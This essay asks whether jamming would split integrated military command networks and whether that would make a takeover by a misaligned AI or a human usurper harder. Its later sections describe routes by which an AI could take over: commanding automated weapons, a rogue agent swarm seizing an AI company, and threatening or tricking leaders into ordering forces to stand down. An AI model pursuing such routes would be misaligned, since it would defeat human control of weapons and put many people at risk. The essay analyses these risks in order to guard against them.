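# Will jamming re-fragment integrated military networks, and would that make AI-run forces safer?

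## Networked forces, jamming and the worry about a single point of control

An integrated military network joins the sensors, command posts and weapons of many units so that data and orders can pass between any of them. The United States has been working towards such a network since 2019, and AI software already helps find targets and propose how to strike them. Some writers on AI safety worry that whoever gained control of the shared system, whether a person or an AI with aims of its own, might direct a whole force through it. One reply is that no such network would survive a serious war, since the enemy would jam its radios, blind its satellites and cut its links. The strength of that reply depends on how these networks work and what their parts do when they lose contact.

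### From sensor to weapon

The kill chain is the military term for the sequence from spotting a target to hitting it. McGiffin (2024), in *Mission (Command) Complete*, divides it into five functions. A sensor collects information, a communicator passes it on, a processor analyses it, a decider chooses what to do and an effector, usually a weapon, carries out the choice. A tank holds all five inside one armoured hull and needs no outside link. Its optics find the enemy, the crew talk to one another, the gunner and a targeting computer work out the shot, the vehicle commander decides and the main gun fires. McGiffin explains that American forces have traditionally liked such compact arrangements because an enemy can break the chain at any function, and fewer machines are cheaper to protect.

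An integrated network spreads the five functions over many machines. *Battle Networks and the Future Force*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a hypothetical case in which a mobile launcher has just fired a hypersonic missile. An early-warning satellite or an F-35 fighter detects the heat of the launch. While other units try to shoot the missile down, radar satellites and aircraft track the launcher as it moves away. Radio and laser links carry tracking data between spacecraft, aircraft and ground sites. Commanders then compare the strike aircraft, ships, submarines and ground-based missile units that could destroy the launcher, considering where each one is, what it carries, how long its weapon would take to arrive and whether another mission needs it more. The machines that find and destroy the launcher may be far apart and belong to different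 services.

At its limit, integration means that any sensor can serve any weapon. Pentagon officials have compared this goal to Uber, according to *Joint All-Domain Command and Control*, a background paper for the US Congress (Hoehn, 2021). Uber's algorithm matches a passenger with the best-placed driver, and the military version would match a target with the best-placed weapon. Planners speak of a kill "web" because other sensors and launchers in the network can substitute for lost ones. This makes the force less dependent on any one machine but more dependent on communication. Steps that a tank crew completes by talking to one another now require a signal to cross open air or space, where an enemy can interfere with it.

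Much of this already runs on a single piece of software, the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It gathers sensor feeds on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how a strike proceeds. An image-recognition model draws a yellow box around a possible target in a live video feed. The user selects it, and the software proposes aircraft or other weapons for the strike and ranks them by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people had earlier moved the same information by hand through eight or nine systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell with more than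 2,000. During the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets.

### The American programmes

The Pentagon calls the wider effort Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. "Joint" refers to the separate services working together, and "all-domain" to land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The effort began in 2019 as JADC2, and the Pentagon added "Combined" in 2023 to signal that allies should share in it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes for Congress, audited the effort in *Defense Command and Control* (2025). The audit describes CJADC2 as a concept to guide spending on many systems, old and new, rather than as a single machine. The early slogan was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told the auditors that people now largely regard this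 idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. The Army, Navy and Air Force each run their own project under the CJADC2 label, and GAO warned that without clearer direction they would keep working largely in isolation.

The Pentagon has since pushed towards centralisation. In a March 2026 memorandum obtained by DefenseScoop, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", meaning a programme with its own lasting line in the defence budget (*Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026). The budget request that DefenseScoop (2026) reported in May would raise spending on the joint command software from about $240 million in fiscal 2026 to more than $2 billion in fiscal 2027. Officials justified the increase as a move from "fragmented deployments" to tools that the whole force shares. In August, DefenseScoop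 (2026) reported that Pentagon leaders had also floated a single program office that would combine Maven with a system for moving data to and from front-line units.

It is not yet clear how much control would pass through such a platform. A former senior defence official, speaking to DefenseScoop about the memorandum, said that software that shows commanders a shared picture and software through which they command are "two fundamentally different things". The difference matters for the risk of a takeover because someone who held the channel for orders could issue them directly, while someone who corrupted the shared picture would have to mislead commanders, who might notice and refuse to act.

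The Army's own project is Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes its four layers. Soldiers and staff use applications, such as a map of friendly and enemy positions. The applications draw on a common data layer, which also offers AI services. An infrastructure layer of computers and storage supports the data layer, and a transport layer of radios and satellite links moves the information. The infrastructure is meant to work with or without a connection to the cloud, so the Army's planners have assumed from the start that the connection will sometimes fail. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) announced that in June 2026 the service settled on one baseline for the data layer and put the defence company Anduril in charge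 of it, with Palantir as a partner. The Army is only beginning to extend the system beyond its two test divisions, and DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports officials saying that some parts might not move forward.

### Four ways to lose a link

Communications are contested when an enemy is jamming, hacking or destroying the links a force relies on. The US military calls the resulting poor connectivity DDIL, short for denied, degraded, intermittent or limited-bandwidth communications. A unit with a denied link receives nothing. A degraded link delivers messages slowly or with errors, an intermittent link comes and goes, and a limited-bandwidth link works but carries little, perhaps a short text but no video. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to presume that most of its future operations will take place where connectivity is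 poor or absent.

Jamming is the best-known cause of lost links. The enemy transmits on the frequencies a receiver uses, so the receiver can't pick out the wanted signal. The equipment usually survives, and the link can return when the jammer stops, moves away or comes under fire.

A cyberattack works through the network's own computers. In a second imagined scenario in the CSIS brief, enemies attack command sites, ground networks and the stations that control satellites. Such an attack can shut a link down, but it can also feed false data through a working link or let the intruder send their own messages. It differs from jamming as a takeover risk because an intruder may be able to use the network rather than just silence it.

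Destruction removes the nodes themselves, meaning anything that sends, receives or relays traffic, such as a satellite, a relay aircraft or a command post. In the same scenario, anti-satellite weapons strike communications satellites and air defences threaten relay aircraft. These losses last until someone replaces the nodes.

A unit may also cut its own link, because radio transmissions reveal its position and could draw artillery fire. The CSIS brief repeats an account by the defence writer Chris Brose of Russian forces who, in 2014, targeted Ukrainian troops whenever they used their radios. In one incident, the Russians telephoned a Ukrainian commander's mother and told her that her son was badly hurt. When she called his mobile phone, they located the signal and killed him with rocket fire. A unit that believes the enemy is listening may go silent even if nobody has attacked the network.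 Often it can still receive orders, but headquarters doesn't know what it is doing.

None of these losses is by itself fragmentation, which is the splitting of a network into parts that cannot exchange data or orders for some period. If one link fails and traffic finds another route, the network has fewer links but is still connected. Fragmentation begins when no route remains between two groups. Each group is then an island whose members can reach only one another. Engineers do not always regard this as failure. CSIS recommends networks that break into smaller subnetworks under attack and rejoin automatically when they can. An island may last for seconds or weeks, and its duration greatly affects what its members can do and how much control headquarters loses over them.

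### Acting without headquarters

Armies had to operate while out of contact with their commanders long before they had radios. Their answer is mission command, in which the commander states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves subordinates to decide how to carry it out. McGiffin quotes US doctrine on "decentralized execution based upon mission-type orders," under which leaders should delegate wherever possible so that subordinates can act on their understanding of the commander's intent without constant contact. According to McGiffin, the practice arose because commanders and their staffs were too far from the fighting to see it or direct it in time.

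A network that shows headquarters the whole battlefield within seconds weakens this reason for delegating, and McGiffin concludes that the US military will have to modify mission command to get the full benefit of JADC2. Jamming restores the reason for delegating, but a force that had grown used to detailed direction from above would lose it when its officers had the least practice working without it.

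Edge autonomy is the machine counterpart of mission command. A platform (a vehicle, aircraft or vessel) or small unit with edge autonomy can sense, decide and act using its own computers when it has no link to headquarters. "Edge" is a computing term for the outer end of a network, far from its central servers. Daniels gives the example of autonomous systems that keep track of targets after losing contact with their operator. A machine might do only that, or it might also choose and attack a target without human input. Edge autonomy differs from mission command because a lieutenant out of contact can see that the situation has changed or that an order has become unlawful, and can answer for the decision afterwards, while a drone relies on the software and instructions its makers and operators gave it before the link failed.

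### The takeover worry, and two separate questions

In a central takeover, one actor, human or AI, seizes a large part of a force through a shared command system. Until recently, separate networks were an obstacle to this in the United States. Each service had built its own tactical network, and Hoehn notes that Army networks could not interface with those of the Navy or the Air Force. This was not planned as a safeguard, and commanders have spent decades trying to fix it, but it meant that an intruder in one system could not direct them all. The other obstacle was the need for people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that military power is spread today over many personnel whose cooperation even a dictator needs, and that AI able to replace them could make their cooperation unnecessary. A force that joins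 its networks and cuts its staff therefore lowers both obstacles. The actor who takes control might be a head of state, a hacker, or a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues objectives its makers did not intend. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, treats enemy tampering and misalignment as distinct risks but adds that a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one. War could increase the danger by pushing governments to give AI systems more access and autonomy. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang suggest this of conflicts outside the great powers in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), though they call it the most speculative part of their argument.

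The reply that war will break the network anyway combines two claims. The first is a forecast that enemies will split integrated networks into disconnected parts, widely enough and for long enough to matter. The second is that a split force is harder for one actor to seize and no more dangerous in other respects. A person can accept either claim and reject the other.

If the forecast is correct and jamming cuts a force into dozens of isolated groups, the force may still be no safer. A usurper at headquarters couldn't direct weapons that keep operating through edge autonomy, but the lawful commander couldn't call them off either. If all the weapons run the same AI model with the same fault, they may also make the same mistake at the same time without communicating.

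If the forecast is wrong because engineers keep the links working under attack, a divided network might still be harder to seize. That would be a reason to build the divisions deliberately, in peacetime. Forethought's report gives advice along similar lines, recommending that governments buy military AI from several providers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

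## Will jamming break military networks apart? The case for and against

Those who predict that war will break integrated networks apart are mostly critics of JADC2 within the American defence world. They fear that the United States will lose battles because it depends on links that an enemy can cut, and few of them have AI takeovers in mind. Those who expect the links to hold are a more mixed group. Some are engineers with designs for sturdier networks, and others assume the network will work and ask how commanders should use it.

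### Why critics expect the network to fail

Maggie Smith, an Army cyber officer, and Jason Atwell, an intelligence analyst at the security firm Mandiant, question the Pentagon's comparison to Uber in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute (Smith and Atwell, 2022). A passenger with no phone signal or a flat battery can't order a car, and they argue that the Pentagon has not properly examined what its own version would do without signal or power. They also doubt that joining everything together makes it safer, because every added device gives an attacker another way in. If the systems were separate, someone who broke into one would still have to break into the rest.

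Their main example is the Viasat hack. As Russian forces prepared to invade Ukraine on 24 February 2022, modems that connected users to the KA-SAT communications satellite stopped working across Europe, including in parts of Ukraine's defence establishment. Smith and Atwell think the most likely cause was a corrupted software update sent through Viasat's central maintenance channel. The satellite's signal was unharmed, but users with dead modems needed new hardware in the middle of an invasion. They write that the hack wiped out the Ukrainian military's ability to communicate, but by their own account it affected only parts of the defence establishment, and Starlink terminals from a different company were soon on their way. The example therefore supports a narrower conclusion than theirs, since one supplier failed and the remedy was to bring in another.

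Metrick bases his forecast in *The Siren Song* on Chinese intentions. Under its doctrine of "systems destruction warfare", China aims to separate American weapons from the sensors and command systems that direct them. Metrick argues that if the United States responds by moving more data faster, it will be investing in what China has spent 20 years preparing to attack. He would replace the large network with small "combat webs" whose members share very little data, contact higher headquarters only occasionally, and don't wait for centrally written orders.

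To illustrate the drawback of long links, Metrick describes a missile that flies 1,000 nautical miles at six times the speed of sound towards a target that moves, on average, every 20 minutes. The strike fails more than half the time if requests for data and permission add five minutes, but succeeds more than three-quarters of the time if they add only one. The flight alone takes about 15 to 17 minutes, so the longer delay brings the total to at least 20 minutes. The difference is this large only if targets move on a fairly regular schedule, an assumption Metrick leaves unstated. If a target were equally likely to leave at any moment, its chance of still being there after t minutes would be e^(−t/20), and the four extra minutes would lower the success rate only from roughly 43% to 35%. Delay still does harm, but how much depends on how regularly targets move. A network can also suffer this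 kind of delay without breaking up.

Daniels's advice that US forces should presume poor or absent connectivity in most future operations may be sound even if most links survive most of the time, because a planner can sensibly presume something unlikely. A unit that trains to operate without links loses some training time if the links hold, but it may lose the battle if it has trained with perfect links and they fail.

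### Fitting command to the links that survive

Bryan Clark and Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, accept that jamming will cut links and would redesign the chain of command around that. In *DoD's JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command*, they propose giving authority over a unit to a commander who can reach it. The usual approach is to fix the hierarchy first and then try to build a network tough enough to carry its orders. The US military now treats mission command, in which junior leaders make their own choices, as a fallback for units that lose contact. Clark and Patt want it to be the normal way of working, partly because an enemy would find many junior leaders harder to predict than a distant headquarters following a plan.

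Clark, Patt and Walton, in *Implementing Decision-Centric Warfare*, propose that command go to whichever unit with a qualified human operator has direct links to the most other units. Suppose jamming cuts a frigate, a patrol aircraft and three drone boats off from fleet headquarters. If the frigate can directly reach the other four and the aircraft only two, the frigate's captain takes charge. Software would track which units are in contact and propose plans they could carry out, starting from a playbook of earlier real or simulated operations. Once the link to headquarters returned, the group would share what it had seen and done, and headquarters would use this in longer-term planning.

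The rule has some awkward consequences. The best-connected unit may also transmit the most, which would make it easier to find. Command could pass back and forth as links come and go. An island of only drones has no qualified human to take charge.

Clark and Patt predict that a network modelled on the Internet of Things, with every sensor, weapon and commander connected, would collapse against a capable opponent. They base this on a judgement of China's abilities and don't estimate how much of the network would survive. In *JADC2 May Be Built To Fight The Wrong War*, Clark also argues that connecting all of the military's equipment across a theatre of war would waste money even if the network worked, because only part of that equipment is useful in any given situation.

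### Why the network might hold

Engineers would protect the network by giving each message several ways to travel. MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Its *Envisioning a New Command & Control (C2) Architecture for All Domain Operations* (2021) addresses the fragility of single kill chains by recommending a kill web with "diverse communications paths". A constellation of low-orbit satellites can lose a few spacecraft and keep working. Directional radios and lasers send narrow beams, which an enemy can disturb only from the right position. In a mesh network every radio relays traffic for the others, so messages can go round a gap. Radio jamming does not affect fibre-optic cable, but the cable can be cut and suits fixed sites better than moving vehicles. The U.S. Army's *Technical firsts in INDOPACOM prove viability of Army 5G for NGC2* reports that soldiers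 in Hawaii used private 5G for a simulated howitzer fire mission.

Having several communication paths helps less if a single cause can disable them all. If four paths are each down 30% of the time, and fail independently, all four are down about 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). But an enemy could attack all four on the first day of a war, or one faulty update could disable software that they share. If such a common failure is in effect 5% of the time, the unit is cut off at least 5% of the time, however many radios it carries.

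In July 2026 the Army declared NGC2 ready to scale and credited it with resilient communications across vast distances (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). By September, III Armored Corps was replacing an older network with it (Lawrence, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, 2026). These decisions show the Army's confidence in NGC2, but they are weaker evidence of how its links would fare against China.

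McGiffin is more interested in what happens to command if the links hold. Fast links weaken the old reason for delegating, and he argues that AI weakens it further by speeding up analysis. The tiers of headquarters between the top and the fighting units then become "extraneous and cumbersome". Autonomous machines may begin to replace subordinate units, and decisions could then move back up the chain without losing speed or precision. McGiffin does not want command simply centralized, because he thinks tactical headquarters will in some respects need more freedom than mission command usually allows.

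McGiffin gives a good reason to expect a well-connected force to centralise, but hardly any reason to expect it to stay well connected in a major war. He lists communication among the functions an enemy can exploit, but he doesn't estimate how often it would fail. His example of the technology in use is US Northern Command's early response to the Covid-19 pandemic. Its commander praised the near-instant data and machine-made insights, but no enemy was jamming the links.

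*Borrow What Works*, a Modern War Institute article by James Andreasen, describes DELTA, Ukraine's shared battlefield software. Andreasen is an Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American group that assists Ukraine. An AI tool flags a probable vehicle in a drone's video, and a human checks it and publishes it to a shared map with its time, location and source. Every authorised user sees the same record. The commander who owns that area can attack with whatever weapon is available, without sending a request up to a distant headquarters. Andreasen points out that Ukraine has used DELTA for four years under electronic warfare and cyberattack. He still wants units to keep local copies of the map, so they can keep working when a link drops and synchronise when it returns. He is therefore arguing for a network that can survive interruptions, not claiming that it can avoid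 them. His account also separates information sharing from the authority to attack, two things that McGiffin joins. Ukraine shares information very widely but gives much of the authority to attack to lower-level commanders.

### RUSI's three networks

Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, thinks planning for a single network is a mistake. In RUSI's *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield* (2023), he proposes three networks that would share data standards but never fully merge.

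| Network | Job | How data travels | Delay it can tolerate | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh radio | Lets neighbouring units see one another and share sightings | Each radio relays small packets for the others | Moderate | Short |
| Kill web | Directs artillery, missiles and air defence | By the fastest path open at that moment | Very little | Medium |
| Combat cloud | Distributes plans and orders, and collects reports | Users upload to and download from shared storage, mainly by satellite | Long | Long |

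Watling gives an example of how a military network could use several kinds of link to cope with jamming. An infantry company spots a target and reports it over a mesh network. The report reaches a vehicle with a laser transmitter, which sends it to a relay drone above the brigade's rear area, and the drone passes it to the headquarters that controls fire. If the laser path fails, a satellite or high-frequency radio can carry the message more slowly. The headquarters uses fibre cable to connect to transmitters some distance away, so an enemy who locates the signal does not learn where the staff are.

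The combat cloud doesn't require the sender and recipient to be online at the same time. In Watling's example, four hidden supply trucks check in by satellite at an agreed interval, download an order with a route attached, close the link and drive off. To stop the order getting through, a jammer would have to block every check-in, whereas a fire-control link may be useless after a gap of seconds.

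Watling expects constant, uneven disruption, in which some paths fail while others slow down, so he wants networks to "degrade gracefully", meaning that they lose functions in a predictable way and warn users when their picture is out of date. He doubts that a network could be so robust that jamming hardly affects it. An enemy could black out a limited area for a limited time, but he considers total denial of the radio spectrum unworkable because the powerful transmitters it requires would be easy to strike. This assumes that the defender can find and reach the transmitters, which would be harder if the enemy used many small, cheap jammers or kept them deep in its own territory.

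Watling also takes a middle position on command. Mesh radios would help front-line soldiers use their own initiative, as Clark and Patt want. But he would usually keep control of scarce, capable weapons at a central headquarters, because a unit under attack can't judge whether another unit needs them more. A break in the network would therefore hurt the kill web more than any other part of his design, since it tolerates the least delay and the people with authority to use its best weapons are at the far end of it.

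### What counts as a broken network

Much of the disagreement shrinks once it is clear how much of the network would break, and where. Metrick's warning of a force with blind eyes and muffled ears sounds like total loss. But he told Losey (2023), in *Military must train to fight when communications break down*, that communications would fail "in places", a claim Watling could agree with.

People can describe the same event in opposite ways. In the exercise Ivy Sting 5, the Army removed satellite and commercial links and cut a unit off from higher headquarters. Information still flowed locally, according to Anduril's account in ASDNews (2026). Anduril, whose software carried the traffic, said this showed the network holding under pressure. A critic could point out that the unit was isolated. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters depends on whether the unit needed anything from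 outside.

A partial loss of communications isn't always better than a total one, which at least makes it obvious that something is wrong. During the Ivy Mass exercise in May 2026, jammers disrupted the communications of 4th Infantry Division soldiers only slightly. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the soldiers decided nobody was jamming them and left their counter-jamming equipment unused.

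A unit's vulnerability to jamming also depends on where it is. A platoon at the front has weak radios and may be close to enemy jammers, while a headquarters in the rear can use cable, large antennas and plenty of power. Critics tend to have the platoon in mind, whereas McGiffin's example comes from a command in the United States. The rear is vulnerable in another way, because a few large headquarters handle so much of the traffic. Mitchell Institute's *Order In Chaos* warns that sending decisions back to a Combined Air Operations Center, the headquarters that runs an air campaign, takes time, loses context and simplifies the enemy's plans.

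The two sides' examples also differ in how long an outage they can tolerate. A five-minute gap can ruin Metrick's missile strike but make no difference to Watling's trucks, so a network could be broken for missile control and adequate for supply in the same hour. Other outages last longer, and a hacked modem may stay out of service until someone delivers a replacement.

Short, local breaks in a network are enough to support the critics' military argument, because they can ruin a strike or confuse a unit. But the claim that war will re-fragment a whole force requires breaks that are both widespread and long-lasting, and most of the critics' examples don't meet that standard. The Viasat hack comes closest, but it spread through a central software channel and involved no jamming.

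### Good links and the habit of acting alone

Watling favours these networks but shares their critics' worry that good links tempt senior officers to direct things they should leave to others. Suppose a divisional commander notices an area that nobody is watching. Under the older arrangement, the staff would look for a spare unit or ask the subordinate commander responsible for the area to cover it, and that officer could object that doing so would endanger another task. With Watling's network, the divisional commander could pick a reconnaissance unit on the screen and redirect it, and the unit's own commanding officer might not know what it was doing or why. Watling thinks it would be "disastrous" if senior commanders routinely interfered in this way.

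Live video increases the temptation, because a brigade commander can now watch events that once only a battalion, company or platoon commander on the spot would have seen. McDermott, in the Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem*, compares this with an episode from 1915, when Aleksandr Svechin commanded a Russian regiment. Svechin was ordered to stay forward and support a neighbouring corps, but the order arrived hours after he had begun to withdraw. Division headquarters still sent him what amounted to a reprimand. A modern network would have delivered the order sooner, but McDermott argues that it could not have made the order suit the situation and might have persuaded headquarters that it knew enough to insist.

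The effect on training may be worse than any single bad order. If links work well in peacetime, junior officers get used to asking for instructions and senior officers get used to giving them. McDermott expects "paralysis when the network fails" in a force that has centralised without developing its subordinates' initiative. A network that fails once in five years could do more damage when it fails than one that fails every week, because its users have had almost no practice working without it.

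It is less certain that good links have this effect. The idea goes back at least to the 1990s, when one prediction, quoted in *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, was that mission command would die "with the last non-digital company command". US Army Transformation and Training Command's *Mission Command* lists a 2025 paper by Stephanie Albanese, an Air Force captain, who warns that initiative may suffer when AI gives every level of command the same data at once. By contrast, *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* portrays AI as helping junior leaders. In its example, a Ukrainian named Shevchenko receives only the information needed to request a strike, while analysts at headquarters are still working through the rest.

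Ukraine's system could support either local or central control. Andreasen saw local commanders who had the authority to decide on attacks themselves. But Ukrinform's *Ukraine deploys unified drone command system in just two months* reported that the drone-management system within DELTA makes its data available simultaneously at every level from battalion to General Staff. A general who wanted to interfere would have the same data as the battalion. The technology doesn't determine how much authority junior officers keep, and a force that delegates only because its links are slow may stop delegating once they improve.

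### Claims that could be measured

Averages don't show the most important difference between the two forecasts. A link that works 99% of the time could fail for about 14 minutes every day or for more than three and a half days once a year. Only the longer failure would isolate a unit for days. A useful record would show when each unit had no route of any kind to headquarters and how long each gap lasted. Clark and Patt's forecast implies frequent gaps for front-line commanders. Watling's implies that some path usually stays open, even if slow.

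The engineers' case requires different paths to fail at different times. The Army now has one way to test this, a system called RNEE that it used at Ivy Mass. RNEE can deny low-orbit satellite and 4G or 5G links in a repeatable way, so testers could run the same attack against two network designs and compare them. The U.S. Army's *Emulating the invisible threat* lists smart routing and continuity of command among the things RNEE can assess. RNEE would reveal less about the effects of a corrupted update or the destruction of a headquarters.

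McGiffin and Metrick disagree about where decisions are fastest. Andreasen suggests that exercises should measure the time from detecting a target to making a correct decision about it. Testers could give the same targets to a central staff with AI and to forward units with little data, then gradually increase the jamming. The central staff, which McGiffin favors, should be faster while the links are good. At some level of disruption the forward units should become faster, so the disagreement is about whether a war would reach that level.

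To test the worry about lost habits, an army could train one unit for a year with reliable links and a similar unit with frequent cuts. It would then cut both off without warning during an exercise and record how long each took to act and how well its decisions matched the commander's intent. If the well-connected unit did just as well, armies could improve their networks without much fear of losing mission command.

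## Would a broken network make an AI takeover harder? The case for and against

If the critics are right, a major war would split an integrated force into isolated groups. Whether this would make a central takeover harder depends on how the takeover would work, since jamming would block some routes and leave others open. Few writers have debated this question directly, and most of the arguments on either side combine work on AI risk with research on military command and on coups.

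### How an AI could come to command a force

An AI with no weapons would have to acquire some before it could overpower a government. It would need money, premises, human helpers and probably factories, and people could notice it at every stage. Khursheed and Turner, in *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over* (2026), argue that military integration gives AIs force they would otherwise have to seize. If armies put AI systems in charge of drones, a misaligned system could skip the stages at which it would be easiest to catch.

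*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) explains how control could become so concentrated. Orders become more specific as they pass down the ranks, so an order to take an island becomes an instruction to steer one ship to certain coordinates or to fire at one target. Everyone along the way has a little room to question the order, delay it or refuse it as plainly unlawful, so a corrupt order from the top doesn't automatically reach the bottom. Automation removes these people, starting with the lowest ranks. In the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of drones that replace human wingmen. In the next step, a lead drone receives a task such as suppressing the air defences in a sector and works out the manoeuvres and attacks for the whole swarm. If automation continued all the way up the ranks, a single hacker,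 coup plotter or misaligned system could take control of a decisive share of the force. Torges calls that the extreme case but argues that the risk starts rising much earlier, as fewer and fewer nodes control that share.

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups is mainly about humans seizing power, but such a coup could also lead to an AI takeover. Someone who used AI to seize a country would have to trust it with weapons, and would have pushed aside the people who might have kept it in check. A misaligned system could then take power from the usurper.

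Another route to takeover begins inside an AI company. Ajeya Cotra investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) quotes her scenario, in which a rogue swarm of agents gains control of an AI company and the systems it develops next, on which governments and militaries may fully depend. The fault would be in the software before any soldier installed it, so jamming on a battlefield would come too late to keep it out.

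Steckler himself doubts that any of this is likely. The US military has more than two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, and people operate most of its equipment, which is locked up and not connected to the internet. As a company commander, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most of today's drones have human pilots, and someone has to switch them on or load them onto a catapult. The Pentagon is also slow to replace old equipment, and used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a separate paper for the Carnegie Endowment, uses autonomous drones as a case study of eight bottlenecks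 that slow the adoption of military AI.

This is good evidence about the present force, and it makes jamming almost irrelevant to the takeover risk for now, because a central AI couldn't drive those tanks and helicopters even with perfect links. It is weaker evidence about a force that has bought the machines Torges describes. Headquarters already use AI, although it hasn't yet replaced the crews. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude, an Anthropic language model, through Maven in the 2026 war in Iran.

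### What a usurper loses when the links fail

A usurper who wants to direct a force in real time must be able to communicate with it. Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that armies have layers of command mainly because of the limits of human cognition. Nobody could give individual orders to 10,000 soldiers. Swarms of robots might not need those layers. An AI that directed 10,000 machines one by one would be formidable, but it would need a working link to every one of them, whereas a general who relies on a few colonels needs only a few links. Jamming would therefore do most harm to the most centralised kind of takeover. Jamming would help less if each swarm had a lead drone of the kind Torges describes, because the usurper would need to get only one short message to each leader, which could then direct the others over short links inside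 the swarm.

Cutting a weapon's link also separates it from the most capable AI. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes drones of a kind already in use in Ukraine. A small vision model runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap, small computer, and judges in a split second whether something is a target. Everything else happens in the cloud. Without the cloud, the drone can still recognise a vehicle, but it has no AI on board that could plan a coup. But militaries don't like losing their AI tools whenever a link fails. *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the US Marines are interested in networks that would keep these tools working without the cloud. The better such networks work, the more capable the AI in each cut-off part of the network will be, so militaries may weaken this protection as they prepare for jamming.

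Steckler describes two other ways an AI might defeat a military. It could build its own weapons in automated factories, in which case jamming at the front would make little difference. Or it could threaten or trick political leaders into ordering their forces to stand down. A broken network could then help the defenders, because a unit that never received the order would keep fighting, though it would also miss a genuine ceasefire order.

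The most general argument for breaking up a force is that a usurper would have to compromise many command systems rather than one. Torges recommends breaking forces up deliberately. He calls this "containment", which he takes from the safeguards that nuclear states apply to their own weapons. It limits how much of the force any one node can reach and avoids any vulnerability that all nodes share.

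Dividing a force among separate command systems can make a takeover far less likely, though it also raises the chance of losing some units. Suppose a force has ten units, a usurper needs seven of them to win, and each command system has a 10% chance of falling to an attack. If a single system controls all ten units, the usurper has a 10% chance of winning. If each unit has its own system and the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of gaining at least seven is about one in 110,000, but the chance of losing at least one unit rises from 10% to 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

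The benefit disappears against a very capable attacker. If each attack has an 80% chance of success, the usurper gets at least seven of the ten units about 88% of the time, which is slightly worse for the defenders than having a single system. The benefit also disappears if the ten systems share a flaw, since one successful attack would then work on all of them. Jamming therefore provides only half of what Torges means by containment, because it limits how far a compromised headquarters can reach but doesn't fix a vulnerability that every unit shares.

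Human crews provide a different kind of protection because they can refuse orders. They can do this whether or not the network is working, so the protection comes mostly from having people in the unit. A broken network helps when the crew would have obeyed, since the order never arrives. But it can also make refusal harder. An officer who gets a strange order would normally call somebody to check it, but may have nobody to call in an isolated part of the network.

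### What research on coups suggests

Coups are the nearest thing to a historical record of central takeovers, and they depend heavily on communications. Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. It treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. An officer may dislike the plotters and still join them if everyone else seems to be joining, because being on the losing side is dangerous. A review in Australian Outlook explains that successful plotters do what Singh calls "making a fact", bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already defected.

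In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh says that for the bluff to work, plotters must convince each person that the coup will succeed and that everyone else thinks so too. A public broadcast does this, unlike social media, because each listener knows that the others heard the same thing at the same moment.

On this account, a broken network would seriously hinder a human coup. The plotters couldn't speak to every unit at once, and officers who heard them couldn't tell who else had. But it would also hinder loyal officers, who would hesitate to resist until they knew that others were resisting. Anyone who could keep one channel open while the others were down would have the advantage. A battalion would be easy to deceive if it heard only that the capital had fallen and couldn't reach anyone to check.

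The theory may put too much weight on who controls the message. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that several coups failed even though the plotters had taken over national broadcasting, including the 2016 attempt against President Erdoğan of Turkey.

Erica De Bruin's work bears on the idea that several separate forces are harder to seize than one. She studies "counterbalancing", in which a ruler sets up presidential guards or militarised police outside the army's chain of command. In *Preventing Coups d’état*, De Bruin (2018) combined data on many countries' security forces with sixteen case studies and found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed. Twelve of the sixteen attempts failed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. Counterbalancing worked mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist,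 and less by making it harder for the forces to coordinate. Members of a rival force may resist because a new regime might disband or demote them, and plotters can't make a believable promise that it won't.

This finding counts against the argument that jamming protects against a takeover. Jamming makes coordination harder, but it gives nobody a new reason to resist, which was the factor that mattered more.

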